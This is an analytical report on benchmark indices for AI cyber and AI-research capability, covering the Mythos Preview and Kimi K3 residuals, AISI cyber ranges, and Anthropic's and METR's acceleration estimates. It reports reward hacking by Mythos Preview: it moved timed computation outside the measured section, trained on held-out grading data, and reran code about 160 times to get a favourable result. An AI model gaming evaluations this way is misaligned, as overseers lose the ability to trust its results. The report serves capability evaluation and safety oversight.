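Epoch's general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so for this analysis Epoch gathered about fifteen and combined them using a modified version of its method for domain indices. In a later version, which adds 34 cyber benchmarks, Epoch modifies the method by first fitting the general and cyber benchmarks together, which puts them all on one scale. It then follows the same steps as for mathematics or software.

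Most of the fifteen benchmarks test exploitation, the ability to turn a known flaw in software into a working attack, and only one concerns defence. The scoring rules also vary. Most record how often a single attempt succeeds, but OpenAI's simulated networks count as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The looser rule is harmless when it applies to every model, because it just makes the benchmark look easier. Some benchmarks have results only from one developer's own reports, so they do little to link different developers' models.

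Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of a straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from two new exploitation benchmarks (ExploitBench and ExploitGym), a test that Anthropic built itself, and the simulated networks of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models.

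### Ahead of the trend, or ahead of its general score

Epoch's seven months is a residual from a trend over time:

cyber score = *a* + *b* × release date + *r*₁

An evaluator who uses general capability as a proxy for hacking ability needs a different residual, from a prediction based on the model's general score:

cyber score = *c* + *d* × general score + *r*₂

If a model is better at everything than expected for its release date, *r*₁ is large but *r*₂ is close to zero. Its general score would still predict its hacking ability, which would only have arrived earlier than expected. If the model is better than expected only at hacking, both residuals are large, and its general score makes it look safer than it is.

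The first residual also depends on what counts as the release date. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, points out that it dates other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement, which makes Mythos Preview look further ahead. The second residual avoids this problem because it doesn't use dates.

The post also estimates the model's general score at about 160.4, using the benchmarks that appear in both Epoch's index and Anthropic's report on the model. Replacing one flawed software benchmark with a better one, SWE-bench Pro, and adding a few others raises the estimate to 161.5.

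| Measure of Mythos Preview | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| General index, Epoch's benchmarks (*How good is Mythos?*) | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| General index, with SWE-bench Pro and others (*How good is Mythos?*) | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| General index, Anthropic's own version | 5 to 7 | |

On Epoch's scale, most of the jump was therefore specific to cyber. At 14 index points a year, seven months equals about eight points. A general lead of one or two months accounts for one or two points, leaving a residual of about six or seven. With this residual, a model whose predicted chance of success on a cyber task with a slope of 0.1 is 20 percent, based on its general score, would actually have about a 32 percent chance.

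If the errors in the two leads are independent, the difference between them could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 months using the first general estimate, and from just above zero to 11 months using the second.

On Anthropic's version of the index, the model was almost as far ahead in general capability as in cyber, so general capability would explain most of its cyber lead. *Over eight months of progress in two* accepts this reading and considers the jump in general capability more worrying than the hacking. But the trend in Anthropic's chart includes only Anthropic's models. A big step for one developer may partly reflect catching up with others, and an evaluator's formula would normally be fitted to models from several developers. The Epoch scale is therefore the better guide to whether such a formula would have failed.

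Part of the residual may also reflect Claude models' usual strength at software engineering, which uses many of the same skills as hacking. A software index might therefore have predicted Mythos Preview's cyber scores better than the general index did. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* provides weak evidence against this. It estimates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4 months with it. This suggests that the model was only slightly ahead of the trend in software, although a single model cannot change a fitted trend by much.

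It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.5's lead in cyber is specific to that domain. *How good is Mythos?* gives no general capability index for the model, and its cyber lead of about three months is small enough to be part of an ordinary lead in general capability.

### Why the two models seemed tied

A month before Epoch's analysis, *How good is Mythos?* had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about cybersecurity. It pooled the available tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead, a difference it called a tie.

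Much of the disagreement comes from saturation. The post's strongest evidence against a large jump was CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past software flaws, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent. Epoch suspects that CyberGym was already saturated at those scores. About 5 percent of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and the instructions are unclear in other ways, so even a perfect hacker would lose points.

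Five index points is about four months of progress. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a model with that lead scores twelve percentage points higher than a weaker model that scores 38 percent, but only two points higher than one that scores 95 percent. Cybench, another saturated benchmark, has only 40 tasks, so two percentage points is less than one task.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out later and were hard enough to separate the models. Even on these benchmarks, the highest achievable score is uncertain. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws allow the result that counts as success, so Epoch treated 65 percent as a perfect score. Epoch's findings hardly changed when the perfect score was set anywhere from 50 percent upwards.

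The other cause of confusion was that AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The first was an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training was complete, and the second was a stronger version that matched what Glasswing participants received. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it scored 68.6 percent on AISI's expert-level challenges and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

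| AISI test | Mythos Preview, early | Mythos Preview, later | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", a simulated company network | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system | none | 3 of 10 | none |

When Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the near-tie in early May, GPT-5.5's count on the company network was 2 of 10. The later counts favour Mythos Preview, but they are small. Two equally good models would show a gap as wide as 6 against 3 by chance more than a third of the time. The evidence for a real difference therefore comes at least as much from the new exploitation benchmarks as from the networks.

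For a safety evaluator, the difference between checkpoints is a more serious problem than the saturation, because an inability argument based on the early version would not have covered the model that Anthropic released. The released model had the same name and general description, but its success rate on the company network was twice as high.

### Single challenges and whole attacks

AISI's narrow tasks correspond roughly to a proxy, and its simulated networks to a harm-relevant task. The narrow tasks are mostly capture-the-flag puzzles, each testing one skill. In a simulated network, which AISI calls a cyber range, a model has to carry out an attack that takes many steps across several machines. The range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

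In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had already described "continued improvement" on the puzzles but "significant improvement" on the networks. The early checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model, and was the first model to finish all 32.

Arithmetic explains some of this contrast. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing all 32 steps of the attack is *p*³². A model that succeeds at 95 percent of steps would complete 19 percent of attacks, and one that succeeds at 99 percent of steps would complete 72 percent. The rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 would require only that the failure rate per step fall from 3.7 to 1.6 percent, which a test of single steps would show as an improvement of about two percentage points.

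Real steps are not independent, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, but the example shows why a first complete attack can look more sudden than it is. *How good is Mythos?* notes that Opus 4.6's best attempt had already reached step 28. Every older model would score zero on a count of completed attacks, but Epoch's index uses the average number of steps completed, which also reflects partial progress.

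Scores also depend on how much computation a model can use. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per narrow task when it measures trends over time, and to 100 million on the networks, where the newest models were still improving when they reached the limit. Without the lower limit, the best models succeed at so many narrow tasks that AISI can no longer calculate a time horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the longest tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on five. These comparisons give each model the same number of tokens, but GPT-5.5 costs a quarter to a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview, so an attacker with a fixed budget might get further with GPT-5.5.

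Both kinds of test probably overstate what a model could do to a well-protected company. AISI's early networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The networks are still proxies for harm, though closer ones than puzzles.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview made a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them. An attacker who starts from nothing needs both skills. Epoch considers the evidence clear for exploitation. No unsaturated public benchmark existed for finding flaws, so Epoch looked at the number of flaws that organisations reported.

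Reports of serious flaws across 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. This could be because Mythos Preview was far better at finding flaws than earlier models, but also because people looked much harder. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Since skill and effort rose at the same time, someone would have to give an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget on the same code to separate their effects.

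The organisations' accounts are mixed. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers but said it had not found any new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said it did a year's worth of testing in less than three weeks, but credited leading models in general, including OpenAI's. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

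The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools over the code when Mythos Preview found one flaw of low severity and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding them. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already fixed the flaws that the earlier tools could find. A code base with almost no flaws left is like a saturated benchmark, because a much better model would find little more than a slightly better one.

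Epoch does find Mythos Preview more accurate in practice. It raises fewer false alarms and rates the severity of flaws more accurately, partly because it can check a suspected flaw by building a working exploit. This saves the people who review its reports a lot of time. Mythos Preview may therefore be better at finding flaws partly because it is better at exploiting them.

### One cyber factor or several

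The cyber index is based on the assumption that a single number describes a model's hacking ability. If the skills of finding and exploiting flaws can improve at different rates, an index made mostly of exploitation tests would miss a model that was unusually good only at finding flaws.

Results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, suggest another division, between narrow tasks and whole attacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed like leading models from four months earlier on narrow tasks, but like those from almost seven months earlier on "The Last Ones". DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but did worse on "The Last Ones" than Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. For both open models, results on narrow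 tasks overstated the ability to carry out a whole attack.

A separate factor for agentic ability, like the one in the biology quiz example, would explain this. AISI doesn't conclude this, because a model can get stuck in a network either because it lacks the hacking skill for a difficult step or because it can't keep a long plan going. AISI also has far fewer networks than narrow tasks, so the larger gap could come from peculiarities of the networks. To tell whether hacking skill or planning is the problem, researchers could start a model just before the step where it got stuck. If it still failed, the problem would be hacking skill, and if it succeeded, the problem would be the length of the attack.

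Assuming that one factor underlies benchmark scores is risky when a model has few results. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases the model's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores cover several kinds of hacking. If Kimi K3 were weak at exploitation but strong elsewhere, its overall score would be too low. The institutes also ran "The Last Ones", where Kimi K3 was behind too, although it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

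### A model below its general score

Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) compared Kimi K3's general ability with that of Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's best public models, but Kimi K3's cyber results were much weaker.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average score | 24% | 32% | |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
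| "The Last Ones": average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

An evaluator who predicted Kimi K3's hacking ability from its general ability would therefore have overestimated it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the gap to an allegation by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had trained the model on Fable's answers. The public versions of leading American models have safeguards that limit help with hacking, so a model trained on their answers might gain general ability without much hacking skill. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and ordinary differences in training data could produce the same gap.

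Mythos Preview scored above its prediction and Kimi K3 scored below its own, which is consistent with growing residuals. But both models attracted attention because they stood out, and any large set of models has a few outliers. To establish that residuals have grown, an analyst would have to compare their spread across all models of an older generation with their spread across all models of a newer one.

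#### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot deliberately lowered the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot had noticed cyber material had unintentionally entered two later stages of training. One stage continues training on selected texts, and the other rewards the model for completing tasks. Moonshot removed the cyber material from both and kept the general programming material.

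The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5 percent. The precautions therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The size of the capability loss depends on the test's slope, which Moonshot has not published. The loss would be about ten index points if the slope were as gentle as WeirdML's, and about four if it were as steep as ARC-AGI's. That is between three and nine months of progress, so filtering may have lowered this model's cyber ability by about as much as Mythos Preview exceeded the trend.

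The mechanism can be written as

cyber = *λg* + *s* + *e*

where *g* is general ability, *λ* is the loading, *s* is skill that comes only from cyber material, and *e* is noise. Filtering reduces *s* and leaves *g* almost unchanged, so the cyber score falls below what the general score predicts. Comparing two versions of one model is much better evidence for this than comparing models from different companies, because nearly everything else stays the same. It is close to the experiment that would show whether abilities rise together because they share a cause or because developers train them all at once.

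Specific training clearly mattered, but K3.1 Pro kept most of its score without it and still beat its predecessor. General programming skill apparently accounts for a good deal of hacking ability, unless the filter missed much of the material.

Filtering makes a general proxy too cautious, but it can also lead to dangerous errors in two ways. First, an evaluator might fit a formula to several filtered models and apply it to an unfiltered one. The formula would reflect the filtered models' low values of *s* and underestimate the new model. Second, the developer might release the weights, as Moonshot planned to do by November 4. Anyone with enough computing power could then train the model on the missing material. Its general scores would hardly change, but its cyber ability would rise, perhaps to the level those scores had predicted. For an open-weight model, an evaluator should therefore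 treat a cyber score below the prediction as a description of the released version, and the prediction as a rough guide to what the model could become.

### Later models

Mythos Preview was exceptional only briefly. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete operations, it succeeded in 36.7 percent of runs, against 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then overtook it on "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. By that summer, four publicly released closed models had completed the network, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. AISI had already argued after testing GPT-5.5 that the gains were not confined to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among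 strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If other developers' models catch up within months, a residual that looks peculiar to one model may be the start of a faster trend for all of them.

AISI responded with harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both Astra models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

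The result is somewhat less impressive because a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models carried out original security research of a kind AISI had not seen before.

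AISI took five months to build the network, but it was saturated from its first use for the two models that solved it, because they succeeded on every attempt. It was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 74 percent, and a test cannot show how far apart models are when all their scores are at the two extremes. The results therefore cannot settle whether the Astra models are better at hacking than their general scores predict. AISI plans a new version with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which would at least show at which stage weaker models fail.

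## Anthropic's use of a capability index in its safety decision

In April 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Mythos Preview could dangerously speed up AI research. The research tasks it had set earlier models were now too easy to show that a model lacked this ability. The company therefore built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to check whether its models' rate of improvement had changed, and found that it had risen. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the danger threshold, mainly because of how it performed in employees' daily work. Seven months later, the company declared that the threshold had been met.

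### The threshold and the saturated research tests

The threshold belongs to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress by automating research, for example by producing two years of progress in one. Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI development speeds itself up, and wants the threshold to trigger near the start of one.

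Anthropic wants to count only the acceleration that AI causes, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying computing power. It expects that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling each researcher's output, because returns to research effort diminish.

For earlier models, Anthropic had used an inability argument. A model that failed a suite of research tasks presumably lacked skills it would need to accelerate research. For each task, Anthropic estimated how many hours a human would need to achieve a given result.

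| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Highest mark, in human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level program | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speed up language-model training | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
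| Write a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |

Mythos Preview passed the highest mark on every task except the compiler. Anthropic left the suite out of its decision because success on these tasks did not show that a model could accelerate research, although failure had been evidence that it could not.

The scores also depended on more than the model's ability. With experimental software around it, Opus 4.6 reached 427× on the first task, more than Mythos Preview did with the standard set-up. Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat. It moved the computation in the training task outside the part that the evaluators timed, and it trained its forecasting model on the data they had set aside for grading. Anthropic discarded those runs.

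### From a score to a rate of progress

Anthropic used the general index to measure the pace of progress rather than to replace the tasks directly, because nobody knows what index score would indicate that a model can accelerate research. The company reasons that if capability is not rising faster than before, AI is probably not speeding up progress.

This reasoning fails if AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if a shortage of computing power would have cut the pace to 60 percent of its old level without AI, an AI that doubled that reduced pace would bring it to 120 percent, which would hardly show on a chart. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy also compares the pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. That covers the problem in principle, but Anthropic has to estimate a pace it cannot observe.

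Anthropic calls its version of the index the AECI. It uses the same item response curve as Epoch's index and covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. The model data come mostly from Epoch's public dataset, while the benchmarks are mostly internal. Each configuration of a model counts as a separate model, so one model tested with and without written reasoning counts as two. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with Epoch's.

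To measure acceleration, Anthropic takes the best configuration of each Claude model and drops every model that did not beat the previous best. It plots the remaining scores against time, chooses a breakpoint, and fits one straight line before it and another after it. The slope ratio is

*R* = *b*₂ / *b*₁

where *b*₁ is the number of index points gained per year before the breakpoint and *b*₂ is the number gained per year after it. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The policy's doubling lies between these values, so the choice of breakpoint determines which side of it the ratio falls on.

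The higher ratio depends almost entirely on one model's score and a two-month interval. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5 and announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so a slope of 67.4 points a year means a gain of about 11 points. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the ratio would have been about 2.8. An error of two points in the model's score would change the ratio by about 0.8.

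### Checks on the slope ratio

Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and used the spread of the results as error bars. Mythos Preview's were large, but the method probably makes them too small. For a simple average of equally informative benchmarks, the variance between such samples, drawn without replacement, is

(1 − 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.25

of the variance between independently chosen sets of benchmarks of the original size. The error bars would therefore be about half as wide as they should be. Random samples also share any bias in the full collection. If a company tracks many software benchmarks because it sells a coding model, nearly every 80 percent sample will have too many software benchmarks as well.

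Removing whole families of benchmarks is a better test for that bias. Anthropic did this and also removed groups of models. It describes the slope ratio as relatively stable in these tests, but adds in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size, but the threshold depends on the size.

Anthropic also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time. Without later models for comparison, a single high score from the newest model can look like a change of trend even when it is nothing unusual. If every past release had looked like a break when it came out, the bend at Mythos Preview would be weak evidence of a real change. Anthropic gives no figures for this check, so outsiders cannot tell how unusual the bend was.

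Anthropic also acknowledges that most of its benchmarks are below Mythos Preview's level, so they do little to make the model's score more precise. The company is most uncertain about which benchmarks to include, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks it already tracked, which prevents it from choosing benchmarks to get a particular answer, but the collection still reflects its earlier choices about what to measure.

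### Why Anthropic did not attribute the bend to AI

Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace. The most direct is that it traced the gains to specific advances by human researchers, who said in interviews that AI models had not helped them significantly. Anthropic says this is the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details of the advances are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but other readers cannot check the claim.

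Another reason is that the jump up to Mythos Preview came from work done with earlier models, so even if AI had caused it, the AI responsible would be those models. This is correct, but it also means that the index could not be used to clear Mythos Preview, because the model's own effect on research would appear only in the scores of its successors.

Anthropic also argues that productivity does not translate directly into progress. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale, and Anthropic calculates that doubling the pace would require an uplift roughly ten times larger. The company does not publish its formula. If progress rises as a power of productivity,

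progress = *u*^*ε*

where *u* is the productivity uplift, then a doubling at *u* = 40 implies *ε* = 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by only 1.3 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated that a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. That implies *ε* = 0.40, and a doubling would then require an uplift of less than six. Whether staff were close to the threshold or far from it therefore depends on a quantity that researchers have not measured well.

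Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

The decision rested mainly on the judgment of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, not on these reasons. After talking to employees and observing their work, the officer concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic illustrated this with several of the model's failures. In one, a user asked whether a piece of code was necessary, and the model gave two confident, contradictory explanations before the user told it to run a simple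 test, which refuted the second. In another, the model reran identical code about 160 times, trying to get a favorable measurement by chance.

Other evidence was more mixed. Of 18 employees in a separate survey, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. An outside tester gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement what Mythos Preview found. Solutions to the problem were unusually easy to check, which suits AI, but the model also had little time to run experiments.

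The officer's judgement is good evidence that the model could not replace the whole research staff, but weaker evidence about acceleration, which might come from a few narrow skills. Anthropic considered acceleration of this kind unlikely because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models. It also expected that staff would easily notice any narrow skill strong enough to matter. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking possible large accelerations before full automation, and for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence. The April decision addressed narrow acceleration more directly than the February report had, but still relied on employees noticing it.

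### What a single index can miss

A narrow skill could advance a long way while barely moving the index. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 200 benchmarks, ten of which test AI research. If a new model gains 20 points more on those ten than on the rest, its index score rises by only about one extra point. At a trend of 15.5 points a year, the model is fifteen months ahead in AI research but only about three weeks ahead on the index, well within the error bars.

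Mythos Preview is a milder example, since on Epoch's scale it was further ahead in cybersecurity than in general capability. Anthropic could have looked for a similar gap in research skills by predicting each model's score on research tasks from the rest of the index and reporting the residual, but by April the research tasks it had were saturated.

The index can also rise without a matching rise in research ability. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and so exaggerate what models can do in messy, real work. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. The data do not cover Anthropic, but if the same gap exists there, a bend in the index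 would overstate the danger, which is safer than understating it.

### The acceleration after April

The result for the next Claude model suggested that the jump might have been temporary. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, put it one point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. But the slope ratio includes only models that advance the frontier, and Opus 4.7 was left out because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. This exclusion makes the ratio slow to show that a jump was temporary.

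By August, other evidence pointed to lasting acceleration. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking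 that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

The estimate was 1.97 against a threshold of two, and its uncertainty was much larger than 0.03, so the true value could be above the threshold. Calling the result "less than two" was accurate, but it made the company's position sound safer than the data justified. An estimate this close to the threshold cannot support an inability argument with any safety margin.

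#### METR's assessment in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check on Anthropic's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

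| Estimate of acceleration since October 2025 | Ratio to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

Estimates range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling depending on the analysis choices, a wider range than the confidence interval. METR suggests two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either explanation would mean that the relation between index score and real capability differs between developers or periods, which is a failure of measurement invariance.

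Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider with access only to public models would therefore have seen less of the change. METR also warned that the index could exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the later pace could look faster by comparison because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

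*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR was confident the current acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI, with other causes playing a large part in late 2025. If AI caused 80 percent of a 90 percent rise in the pace, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than a doubling, but the policy requires only that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of one.

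Staff reports pointed the same way but are hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A twelvefold uplift would speed up progress by 1.6 times with the value of *ε* that Anthropic's April figures imply, and by 2.7 times with Greenblatt's value. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees answered quickly in an informal poll. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, used the volume of code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that, if the code was of equal quality, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output.

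Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

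#### Capabilities that are harder to measure

METR's own tests were also approaching saturation. METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

METR has published a report titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Adding harder tasks helps only for a while. If time horizons double about every four months, as AISI estimated from METR's data, models would be able to handle tasks four times as long as they can now in about eight months. Evaluators may need longer than that to write such tasks and pay people to attempt them for comparison. When evaluators fall behind, the general index becomes least precise for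 the newest models, which are the ones safety decisions concern.

#### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic announced on November 10, in an amended filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision "on what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The day before, Anthropic had published a card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it placed the model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

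The delay between research and benchmark scores, which in April had been a reason not to attribute the bend to AI, was by November a reason to act before the scores were conclusive. The filing describes much of the evidence as coming from "lagging indicators", and Anthropic had already acknowledged that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Basing the decision on forecasts avoids this delay, but outsiders cannot examine those forecasts. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

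Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications. Under its policy, it plans closer monitoring once it reaches the threshold, including records of critical AI development work and automated searches for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems.

### A rule for monitoring a proxy

Anthropic changed its measure after the old one saturated, then relied on judgement when the new one was ambiguous. A developer could instead decide in advance when to stop relying on a proxy. The rule below is this report's own proposal, based on the evidence on benchmark factors, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. No developer is known to have adopted or tested it.

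The developer first needs results on a harm-relevant task for about a dozen existing models that differ in strength, speciality and, where possible, developer. It fits a formula that predicts these results from the proxy. For each new generation, it then runs the task on at least two models, including the most capable. It also tests the first model after any major change in training, tools or data filtering. It should test the version it intends to release, with the tools that users will have, because an early checkpoint can be much weaker. For AI research, the task could be a set of unpublished research problems that old and new models attempt with the same budget.

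At every release, the developer also refits several inexpensive statistics, using only older models to set the normal range.

| Statistic | What it can reveal | Result that calls for more harm-relevant tests |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy's loading on the general factor, corrected for range restriction | A changed loading | A fall below the range in earlier refits |
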